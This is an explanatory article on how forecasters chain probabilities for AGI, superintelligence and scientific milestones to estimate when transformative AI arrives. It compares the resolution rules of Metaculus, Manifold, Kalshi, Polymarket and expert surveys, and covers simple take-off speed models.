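# Forecasting transformative AI by a given year: how odds on AGI, superintelligence and scientific milestones are combined

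## What does it mean to forecast transformative AI through a chain of odds?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who plan around it usually want to know the probability that it will arrive by a given year, such as 2035. That is hard to estimate directly, so forecasters often make three smaller estimates. They first estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. They then estimate how long it will take to get from AGI to superintelligence, which is AI that is better than the best humans in nearly every field. Finally, they estimate how long superintelligent systems would need to solve a hard scientific problem, such as proving a famous conjecture. Together, the three estimates form a chain, and each one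 is a link.

The last link, a proof, serves as a dated sign that AI can do the work of scientists, though it would not itself transform an economy. Doing that work is one of the main ways people expect AI to become transformative. How good a sign the proof is depends on what "transformative" means, and writers differ on that more than the short definition above suggests.

### Transformative by effect, or by capability

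The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. The first is AI that precipitates a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky thought this left a great deal of room for judgement, so he added a longer definition based mostly on capability. AI meets it if it could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that ends up driving such a transition. AI also meets it if it could perform the tasks behind most full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. The longer definition also includes surveillance systems, autonomous weapons and other AI technologies if they drive such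 a transition themselves. Karnofsky said that neither definition strictly implies the other, but he expected that anything meeting the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter.

The forecast year can depend heavily on whether transformative AI is defined by capability or by effect. Suppose a laboratory builds systems in 2032 that could do most jobs, and firms and regulators then take ten years to put them to use. Transformative AI arrives in 2032 if defined by capability but in about 2042 if defined by effect, and confirming the later date may take some years of economic data. Open Philanthropy's forecast leaned towards dating by capability. It gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would be developed by 2036. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* explains in a note that the full impact need not have arrived by then, though it might be more or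 less locked in.

Muehlhauser worried mainly that most people who read the definition took it to mean a much smaller change than Open Philanthropy intended, perhaps because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than those that accompanied the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

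Other writers have used numbers to define transformative AI. Ajeya Cotra, who published a long forecast of transformative AI in 2020, told an interviewer in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that she had in mind systems capable of causing a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to roughly 1% a year after it. If the world economy now grows at about 3% a year, a tenfold increase would mean about 30%. Her definition is based on an economic effect, but the systems only have to be capable of causing it. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, set the threshold at AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. Unlike Karnofsky's similar clause about jobs, which requires only that AI could do the work, the survey's definition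 requires AI to have taken it over. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticizes both approaches. It argues that the share of work gives only a lower bound and that it is unclear which work counts as economically useful. It also argues that the comparison with the industrial revolution leaves it far from obvious what would count as a comparable change.

AGI and superintelligence are defined by what an AI can do, regardless of its effect on the economy, a distinction made in *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, which is a discussion site for AI safety research. Karnofsky took his definition of AGI from Wikipedia's wording of the time, a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human being can. For superintelligence, he quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance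 of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Take-off is the passage from AI at roughly human level to superintelligence, and take-off speed is how quickly that happens. Each forecasting question about AGI has its own written test in place of the general definition, and the tests differ a good deal.

Economists tend to treat the two kinds of term as interchangeable. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, opens with the comparison to the Industrial Revolution and then turns to predictions of AI that matches or exceeds human cognition across virtually all domains. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be the looser term. He could imagine systems that lacked many ordinary human abilities but could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution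 did. If so, transformative AI could arrive without AGI or superintelligence, and a chain of odds that requires both would leave out that possibility.

Karnofsky later narrowed the idea to something closer to the last link in the chain. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he set out to forecast the year of "PASTA", a process for automating scientific and technological advancement. PASTA is a capability, and an AI solving a famous problem is only partial evidence of it, because a system might be excellent at proofs but useless in a wet lab.

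### How to read a forecast with a date in it

A neighbour might estimate that a family's new kitchen has a 25% chance of being finished by the end of March, a 50% chance by the end of April and a 75% chance by the end of June. These are *cumulative* probabilities. Each is the chance that the event has happened by that date, so the figure can never fall as the date moves later. The chance that the kitchen is finished in May or June is 75% minus 50%, or 25%.

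The end of April is the neighbour's *median*. This means they give even odds that the kitchen will be ready by then, not that they expect it to be ready then. The end of March and the end of June are the lower and upper *quartiles*, and half of the probability lies between them. Another quarter lies after June, and may include the chance that the fitter goes bankrupt and the kitchen is never finished. Forecasts of AGI have the same shape, usually with a much longer tail on the late side.

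A *conditional* probability, written P(B|A), is the chance of B given that A has happened. Suppose the cabinets are due in February and the neighbour thinks they have a 60% chance of coming on time. The neighbour puts the chance of a finished kitchen by the end of April at 70% if the cabinets come on time and 20% if they come late. The on-time case contributes 60% of 70%, or 42 percentage points, and the late case contributes 40% of 20%, or 8. The total is 50%, which agrees with the median. Multiplying 60% by 70% and stopping there would give 42%, which leaves out the chance that the kitchen is finished by then even though the cabinets come late. It is easy to make the same mistake when the condition is the arrival of AGI.

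### Where the numbers come from

Published odds on AI come from real-money markets, play-money markets, the forecasting platform Metaculus, and surveys or panels of experts.

Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money markets. On Kalshi, a "Yes" contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 30 cents can be read as a probability of about 30%. Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* explains this using expected value. If the event has a 40% chance, the contract is worth 40 cents on average. A trader who believes the chance is 40% and sees a price of 30 cents expects to make ten cents a contract, and buys. In theory, this buying pushes the price up until nobody sees a bargain. But Kalshi's *How to Read Probabilities* lists fees, thin trading, hedging and limits on traders' capital among the reasons why "Yes" and "No" prices may not add up to exactly a dollar.

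Polymarket's headline figure is the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, so it may not be a price at which anyone has traded. If buyers offer 34 cents and sellers want 40, the site shows 37%, although someone buying immediately would pay 40 cents. When the gap is wider than ten cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead.

Manifold works in much the same way but uses a play currency, mana, which cannot be converted to cash. New users get 1,000 mana free. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* explains, with some complications, why people would still bet carefully: the mana a person has accumulated is a rough proxy for how well they forecast, so they are playing for reputation. A more important difference for AGI questions is that the person who creates a Manifold market also resolves it. They may use their own judgement, and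 moderators overturn the result only in exceptional circumstances. A Manifold price on AGI therefore depends partly on what traders expect the market's creator to call AGI.

Metaculus forecasters enter a probability, or draw a curve over dates, rather than trading shares at a price, and the platform scores them on accuracy once the answer is known. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, they compete for leaderboard places and medals, and in some tournaments for cash, but they stake none of their own money. The published figure, the community prediction, is a median of individual forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. Metaculus gives an example with three forecasters. Alex says 80% and Bailey 60%, so the median is 70%. When Cedar joins at 20%, it drops to 60%, the middle of the three forecasts. (An ordinary average would drop to about 53%, because an outlier affects it more.)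 When Bailey withdraws, the median falls to 50%, halfway between the remaining two. The figure changes even though nobody has learned anything new about the event, so on a question with few active forecasters, a shift of ten points may mean only that somebody joined or left.

For date questions, Metaculus shows the community's median, quartiles and cumulative curve. A single market gives only one point on such a curve, the chance that the event happens by the market's deadline, but several markets with successive deadlines can approximate the rest.

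Survey respondents are often given a probability and asked for the year instead. Karnofsky discusses a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2014, in which AI researchers gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. For the 10% chance, the median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, so some much later answers must have raised the mean. Karnofsky trusted such surveys only a little. He suspected that people who agree to answer are unusually keen on the technology and, above all, that they answer off the cuff, with little attempt to break the question into smaller parts.

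### Why split the question at all

One reason to combine odds is that prediction markets offer few direct forecasts of transformative AI. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus, writing in Asterisk (2026), reviewed the markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and found only dozens that track AI, with about $25 million traded on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date. Some cover only which AI is best this week. Someone who wants odds on a scientific revolution by 2035 will find little there to use directly, and has to build the estimate from questions that people do forecast.

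Ideally, the later odds in the chain would come from conditional questions. Metaculus offers these in pairs, one for the case where a first event happens and one for the case where it doesn't, and cancels the one whose condition isn't met. But according to Asterisk, the people who might use such forecasts have not adopted them, and forecasters face serious technical barriers. So people often take the odds from separate questions, written at different times and for different purposes.

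Splitting a forecast into parts also helps readers see what it rests on. When Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, he admitted that his view drew on many undocumented conversations and that he could not hope to be very convincing. A single number like that is hard to dispute. Cotra's 2020 report split the problem by inputs instead of milestones. As Epoch AI describes it, she asked in which year a developer might be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. Readers can dispute the computation and the budget separately.

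A chain of milestones allows the same thing. Take two invented forecasters who both give 15% to one particular path to a hard scientific result by the end of 2035, where each percentage after the first is conditional on the steps before it:

| Step | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2031 | 60% | 25% |
| Superintelligence within two years of AGI | 50% | 75% |
| The result within two years of superintelligence | 50% | 80% |
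| All three | 15% | 15% |

(The 15% covers this path only. AGI in 2033 with a very quick take-off could also get there by 2035, and so could a route that skips AGI, and a full forecast would have to add those in.)

A and B agree on the final probability for different reasons. A expects AGI fairly soon and slow progress after that, while B doubts that AGI is close but thinks the rest would follow fast. If AGI did arrive by the end of 2031, A would give the remaining two steps a 25% chance, and B would give them 60%. A survey that asked only for the final probability would miss this disagreement and record a consensus.

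## What has to happen for an AGI question to resolve?

The first event to forecast is the arrival of AGI, and its date depends on which question's written rules a forecaster uses. A system that most people would consider well short of AGI could satisfy one question's rules, and the same question could stay open for years after another system starts doing most of the world's office work.

### Metaculus's two sets of tests

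Metaculus has two main AGI questions, each with a list of tests that a single system must pass. The easier one concerns "weak AGI" and dates from January 2020, when Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four conditions. The system must be able to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation
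- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests what pronouns refer to (if the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, what is too big?)
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 of its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

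*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can keep probing for whatever the machine does badly, whereas an exam paper is the same for everyone who takes it.

The harder question, about the "first general AI system", opened in August 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a play-money copy that uses the same rules. Here the system must be able to:

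- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges set out to unmask the machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, when given suitable robot hardware and human-readable instructions
- score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge
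- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark named APPS, counting only its first answer to each

One successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for building the car. The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it builds the car. This requirement excludes a chatbot and a robot controller combined just to pass the tests.

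The question can resolve in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets every condition, or its developers can make a confident, credible statement that it would. Failing that, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. The weak AGI question can resolve in the same three ways. In each case, the resolution date is the day the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the decision comes much later.

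Both questions can therefore resolve to a date in the past. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a lower quartile of 23 September 2026 for weak AGI, so its forecasters gave about a 25% chance that a qualifying system was already public. (Some of that 25% may come from people who had not updated old forecasts.)

Manifold's *AGI When?* requires only that an AI can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. On 9 May 2026 it showed an expected year of 2046, which is an average, not a median.

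### Questions that people settle by judgement

Manifold also has a series of markets, one per year, on whether AGI will arrive before that year. They define AGI as AI that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience. There is no list of tests, so the market's creator has to judge whether AGI has arrived. In early 2025, traders gave AGI a 14% chance of arriving before 2026 and a 47% chance of arriving before 2028.

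*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), defines AGI much more exactly. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. But panellists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so the date depends on how quickly experts change their minds as well as on the technology.

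Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It would be a mistake to read this as even odds of AGI by 2050. Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median then falls in the late 2050s, if one draws a straight line between the last two points. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions don't have to come from the same person.)

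### Contracts on an announcement

The real-money contracts do not define AGI. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI pays out if the company announces that it has attained AGI by the end of 2029, and Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing on a crypto wallet's site, gives OpenAI as the only source for checking this. Polymarket's contract for 2025 was similar but also accepted a consensus of credible reporting. Its "Yes" price had fallen to 0.1 cents by the last trades recorded on Struct, a site that tracks such contracts.

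Kalshi has a broader contract on whether any company will announce AGI, and its rules are stricter about wording. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a company must explicitly state that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. A claim to have built an "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" system doesn't count. The company can be private, but at least two of the listed news organisations must have covered its finances or profile. People who hold material non-public information may not trade, which is sensible because a few executives decide whether to make the announcement.

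None of these contracts requires the announcement to be true. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in a survey of definitions by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but the contracts don't oblige the company to use that definition. OpenAI has also had commercial reasons to care about the label. By early 2025 there were reports that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, and that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

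### Questions about economic growth

Transformative AI can also be defined numerically. In a follow-up to its 2022 tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute defined it as any scenario in which world GDP for a year, adjusted for inflation, exceeds 115% of the highest GDP in any earlier full year. Comparing with the highest earlier year excludes recoveries from a slump. If a war cut output from 100 to 80 and it recovered to 95 the next year, output would have grown almost 19% that year but would still be well below the threshold of 115.

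This test is demanding even if AGI is assumed to have arrived. Metaculus asks what world GDP growth will be five years after AGI. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast was 7.41% and the upper quartile was 11.6%, so forecasters gave less than a 25% chance to growth of 15% or more, although only 35 people had answered.

The LEAP panel gave higher odds of large effects when the question did not mention growth. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel where AI would rank in 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies by their impact on society. Level 9, "technology of the millennium", is close to the usual meaning of transformative AI, since its example is agriculture. Experts gave an average of 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. The total of 35% is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by their other answers. The comparison is rough because one figure is a mean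 and the other comes from medians, but it suggests that many panellists think AI could transform society before a majority of them agree that AGI exists.

### Where the figures stand

| Question | What settles it | Latest value, with its date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak AGI | Four tests, none of them physical | Median 3 September 2027; quartiles 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029 (26 October 2026) |
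| Metaculus, first general AI | Four tests, including the model car | Median 8 November 2030; quartiles 26 March 2028 and October 2036 (26 October 2026) |
| Manifold, *AGI When?* | An adversarial Turing test | Expected year 2046 (9 May 2026) |
| Manifold, yearly markets | Judgement: any intellectual task | 47% before 2028 (early 2025) |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 (3 April 2026) |
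| Kalshi, any company | A company explicitly claims AGI | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 (8 June 2026) |
| Polymarket, OpenAI in 2025 | OpenAI announces AGI | 0.1% (last recorded trades; deadline 31 December 2025) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | Most panellists agree AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (April–May 2026) |
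| Metaculus, growth five years after AGI | World GDP figures | Median 7.41% a year (26 October 2026) |

In late July 2026, the Metaculus medians were August 2028 for weak AGI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. By late October, they had moved earlier by about one year and two years respectively. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had previously slipped from 4 April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 by 30 October 2025. Even after the recent change, it is seven months later than it was in February 2025.

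All of these figures predate 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with the company's model Claude. A more recent forecast comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Inc. Russia reported after the proof that he had raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. This is a personal estimate with no resolution rules.

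### How far the wording moves the date

The medians of Metaculus's two questions are just over three years apart. Much of that gap probably comes from the model car test, since robotics has lagged behind language and coding. But the other tests differ too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the model car test alone.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a milestone that requires no robotics, which is AI that can automate all white-collar work. The writer Zvi reported in *Quickly, There's No Time*, on 18 November 2026, that the group's forecasters gave this a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Metaculus forecasters gave the system that must also build the car slightly less than a 25% chance of arriving by then. Here, too, wording explains only part of the difference, because the forecasters are different people and those at AI Futures had just shortened their timelines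 in response to new evidence from METR.

A company might announce AGI without achieving it, or achieve it without announcing it. In early 2025, Polymarket traders gave a 27% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year, and Kalshi traders gave 24%, while Manifold traders gave only a 14% chance that anyone would achieve it. If companies announced only AGI they had, an announcement by OpenAI could not be more likely than AGI from any source. Either the real-money traders expected some hype or the platforms disagreed.

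Big claims about AI can also fail to settle the contracts. Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) reported the Nvidia chief's claim that AGI had arrived while bets on an OpenAI announcement were still open. His remark could not settle those bets because he doesn't speak for OpenAI. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, went further in November and called the Riemann proof a sign that superintelligence is arriving, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Wang's statement would not count under Kalshi's any-company contract either, because he was talking about a proof made with a rival's model and did not say that Meta had achieved AGI.

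The clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from a survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 2047. Others were asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 2116.

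An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The numbers are now three years old, and researchers may well give earlier dates today, but the gap still shows how much a published date can depend on the question's wording. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that people report the task answer far more widely than the occupation answer, and proposes a single estimate that combines both. Anyone who has seen only the task answer will think AI researchers expect full automation much sooner than the occupation answer suggests.

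### A hard case: the office worker that can't build the car

Suppose that in 2028 a company has a system that does every job a person can do from a laptop, at expert level and at a reasonable price, but the system can't assemble the Ferrari when it controls a pair of robot arms.

Metaculus's general AI question stays open because the developers can't credibly say that the system meets every condition, and the committee would have to ignore one condition to vote yes. The delay might be short, since a system that does all remote work can also do robotics research. But if the system met that condition by writing a separate program to control the robot arms, people could argue over whether the result was "unified".

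The weak AGI question should resolve because it has no physical test. It could still fail to resolve if the training data contained too many SAT papers or if nobody ran the Turing test. A credible statement from the developers would substitute for the missing Turing test, and the resolution would be backdated to the day they first described the system publicly.

Manifold's yearly markets would probably resolve to "Yes", because car assembly is not an intellectual task in the usual sense. *AGI When?* is less certain to do so, because a system can be excellent at accounting and still be bad at passing for a human.

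The LEAP definition fits this system well. It covers only non-physical work, so the car is irrelevant. The remaining conditions are that the system is on sale and under the cost limit, and that most of the panel agrees it qualifies. If the company kept it for internal use, it would not count, however good it was.

Kalshi's two contracts depend on who built the system and what they call it. If Google built it and described it as "AGI-level", neither contract would resolve to "Yes". If Google said outright that it had achieved AGI, the any-company contract would resolve to "Yes" and the OpenAI contract would stay open. The growth question would also stay open until firms had used the system on an enormous scale. Neither AI Impacts milestone would have been reached, because both include physical work.

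Platforms could therefore resolve their questions differently for the same system, some as "AGI in 2028" and others as "no AGI yet", even if everyone agreed about what it can do.

### When one definition implies another

Differences in wording do put some limits on the odds. Take a strict definition S and a looser definition L, and suppose that anything that meets S must also meet L. Then L can't happen later than S. Every possible future in which S has happened by a date t is also one in which L has happened by t, which gives

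P(S by t) ≤ P(L by t), for every date t.

The same holds for medians and quartiles. If there is a 50% chance of S by 2035, there must be at least a 50% chance of L by then, so the median for L is 2035 or earlier.

Kalshi, for example, has one contract on OpenAI announcing AGI and another on any company announcing it. An explicit announcement by OpenAI is also an announcement by a company, so the OpenAI contract should never have the higher price. For announcements before 2030, the OpenAI contract was at 44% in April 2026 and the any-company contract was at 71% in June, which fits that rule. If both prices had been from the same day, the 27-point difference would be the chance that another company announces AGI before 2030 and OpenAI doesn't.

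The growth definitions work the same way. If the economy starts the year at its highest level so far, world growth of 30% that year, about what Cotra's tenfold acceleration would mean, also passes the 115% test. The chance of 30% growth by any date therefore can't exceed the chance of passing that test.

The inequality is not guaranteed to hold for Metaculus's two questions, even though one is meant to be harder than the other and their October medians and quartiles are in the expected order. The harder question does not include the weak question's Atari game or its limit on SAT papers in the training data. A system could therefore build the car, pass the exams and fool the judges, and still fail the "weak" question because of what its developers trained it on. Anyone who relies on the inequality here is assuming that developers or a committee will overlook such technicalities.

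Two Manifold figures show why that check matters. *AGI When?* had an expected year of 2046, while Manifold's copy of the general AI question, which requires a Turing test and three other things, had an expected year of 2036. If the two Turing tests were the same, the copy should not have the earlier year, because it requires more. But the *AGI When?* test may be more demanding, and only 23 people had traded on the copy, so this is weak evidence that anybody holds inconsistent beliefs.

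### Tests that nobody runs

Some of these tests may never take place, whatever AI can do. The Loebner contest has not run for years. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader asked what would happen if nobody tried a Loebner-style test and experts disagreed about whether a system would pass. Another doubted that any developer would remove SAT questions from its training data to satisfy a Metaculus rule. Traders also disagreed about whether AI had already met the Montezuma's Revenge condition.

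This pushes the forecast dates later for reasons unrelated to capability. A laboratory with a very strong model has little to gain from testing it on a 1984 video game under a 100-hour limit. The harder question also relies on older tests, and by early 2025 most of the best models had no published scores on MMLU or APPS. A forecast for either question therefore depends partly on whether anyone is expected to run the tests.

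Some people also worry that the tests are too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve to "Yes" if its creator finds it absurd to call the winning system AGI, perhaps because some basic limitation would stop it from running a company or developing new medicines. The market stood at 76% in April 2026, but it had only seven traders and almost no money behind it, so the price shows little more than that a few people share the worry.

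The argument for fixed tests is that the people judging the result may be biased. One trader in the weak AGI discussion refused to bet because the outcome depended on "industry experts", who might exaggerate what their own products can do. He compared this to asking a car salesman how good the car is, and wanted a test that a system either passes or fails. The market's creator also had a conflict of interest, because he would decide the result and was betting on "No" himself. Another trader replied that the Turing test is not well defined either, and that chatbots had already beaten some versions of it.

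That reply has some merit, because a fixed test only prevents disputes if somebody runs it and people agree on what counts as a pass. Kalshi's any-company rules come closest to removing disputes, but only by measuring what companies say. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that prediction markets keep catching people out by "gaming resolution criteria". Metaculus's rules are a compromise in which the tests come first, but a vote of three people can settle the date if nobody runs them.

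## How long do forecasters expect between AGI and superintelligence?

The second step in the combined forecast is the time from AGI to superintelligence. The median Metaculus forecast for this gap was just under three years in October 2025, but the range around the median was very wide.

### Metaculus's two gap questions

Metaculus has two questions about the gap, and forecasters answer both in months. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, the user casens (2021) asked how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear. To qualify, an AI must match or beat the best humans at any task people could do in 2021, or be able to learn to do so within seven days. Physical tasks such as professional sport count, but the AI may design separate robots for them.

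The other question has an easier criterion. In *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, Barnett asked in 2020 about the first superintelligent "oracle", an AI that only answers questions and so doesn't need robots.

| Date | Superintelligent AI: median months (quartiles) | Chance of over 50 years | Oracle: median months (quartiles) | Chance of over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
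| 20 October 2024 | 48 | – | 20.8 | – |
| 23 November 2024 | 42.2 (12.1 and 141.6) | 10.7% | 19.7 | – |
| 26 December 2024 | – | – | 19.7 (4.5 and 119.1) | 16.1% |
| February–March 2025 | – | – | 19.1 (5.0 and 97.8) | 14.6% |
| 4 July 2025 | 29.9 (8.2 and 120) | 12.1% | – | – |
| 28 October 2025 | 32.6 | – | 22.4 (5.0 and 159) | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 32.8 (9.5 and 135) | – | – | – |

On Metaculus, the median for superintelligent AI fell from 48 months in October 2024 to about 30 in July 2025, then rose to almost 33. New participants may explain some of this, since casens's question grew from 283 forecasters in November 2024 to 332 by October 2025. The oracle median moved much less, from 19.1 months in early 2025 to 22.4 in October 2025. The latest of these figures is more than a year old, so none reflects events in 2026.

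On 30 October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance to a gap of less than 9.5 months and another 25% to a gap of more than 135 months (over eleven years). A gap of between one and ten years therefore got less than half of the probability. In July, Metaculus had shown a 12.1% chance of a gap longer than 50 years, some of which presumably came from people who think superintelligence will never arrive. Forecasters also gave a 1.2% chance to a gap of less than a day, which could happen if the first system known to pass the weak AGI tests were already superintelligent.

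In July, the median gap was two and a half years, but the average was over six years because the 12.1% chance of a gap longer than 600 months adds more than 72 months to the average by itself.

The spread could mean that each forecaster is very unsure, or that some confidently expect months while others confidently expect decades. In the second case, the median could be a length that few of them consider likely. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, gives a reason why each forecaster might be unsure. Progress depends on some combination of research talent and computing power, and nobody has seen what happens when there is far more talent than computing power to use it on, so self-improvement could "fizzle out" or "go vertical".

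Manifold has markets on whether the gap will be very short. One of them, *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, requires both superintelligence and disruptive social, political or environmental change within six months of AGI. On 1 February 2026, traders gave this a 20% chance of happening before 2030, with very little play money at stake. The 20% covers both the chance that AGI arrives in time and the chance that a fast take-off follows. If traders had given AGI a 60% chance of arriving early enough, for example, the implied chance of a fast take-off after it would be about one in three.

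Another Manifold market measures the gap by polling users every month on whether weak AGI and weak superintelligence exist, without defining either. Once more users answer yes than no about AGI, the market resolves to "No" if seven or more months pass before the same happens for superintelligence. A third of respondents already thought weak AGI existed when the market opened, so the result will depend heavily on how people use the two terms.

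### Where the clock starts

Both Metaculus questions start the clock at weak AGI, so it is a mistake to add the gap to the date for the harder AGI question. In late October 2025, the median for weak AGI was September 2027, and 33 months after that is June 2030. The median for the first general AI system was June 2033, and adding 33 months to that gives March 2036. Choosing the wrong starting date therefore delays superintelligence by almost six years. (Adding medians is only a rough method, but it is good enough to show the size of the mistake.)

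The error counts some progress twice. A superintelligent AI could assemble the model car and pass the harder question's other tests, so the time from weak AGI to superintelligence already includes the time needed to reach those abilities. The gap between the stronger milestone and superintelligence is therefore shorter, and neither question provides an estimate of it.

The correct sum also has a problem, because it puts superintelligence in 2030, three years before the median forecast for the less demanding general AI system. About 1,800 people answered the general AI question and only 332 answered the one about the gap, so the smaller group may have expected faster progress.

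The early start also affects what the gap includes. A system could pass all the weak AGI tests and still be unable to run a research project for a month. The work of making it reliable and able to learn on the job would then fall between weak AGI and superintelligence. A forecaster who defines AGI as an AI that can do every office job would count that work as coming before AGI.

### Why the gap could be so short or so long

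The argument for a short gap is that AI can do AI research, so better AI speeds up the work of making AI better still. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, and researchers need computing power to test their ideas, however many they have.

A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose AI does all the research at a laboratory, and the first doubling of its capability takes six months. Let *k* be how many times more research effort each doubling needs than the one before, and let *g* be how many times faster research goes after each doubling. Then

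time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × *k*/*g*.

If *k* is smaller than *g*, each doubling takes less time than the last and progress accelerates. If *k* is larger, progress slows down, even though AI is doing all the research. With invented values for *k* and *g*, five doublings take:

| *k* (extra effort needed) | *g* (gain in research speed) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
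|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 25% shorter | 18 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 15% longer | 41 months |
| 3 | 2 | 50% longer | 79 months |

The second row has the same *k* as the first, but research speeds up less because the laboratory is short of computing power for experiments. This is enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown. In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only 24 months in total. No real process could continue like that, but this is why people call the case a singularity or an intelligence explosion.

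Small disagreements about *k* and *g* can therefore produce very different estimates of the gap. Someone who is unsure whether *k* or *g* is larger should give substantial probability to both a short gap and a long one, as Metaculus forecasters do.

### What the models predict

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model was one of the earlier attempts to quantify this process. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and modelled AI taking over more of them as it improved. The main parameter is his estimate of how much more "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) developers need to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. The less they need, the faster the take-off. Much of this take-off happens before AGI, so its length can't simply replace Metaculus's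 gap between AGI and superintelligence. With Davidson's original settings the model gave AGI in 2040, and with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Davidson and Houlden later wrote a paper for Forethought, a research organisation, about what happens when AI improves its own software without extra computing power. Their key parameter, the return to research effort, corresponds to *k* above. They estimated it mainly from how quickly AI systems have become more efficient at reaching the same performance. They thought it about 60% likely that this self-improvement would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

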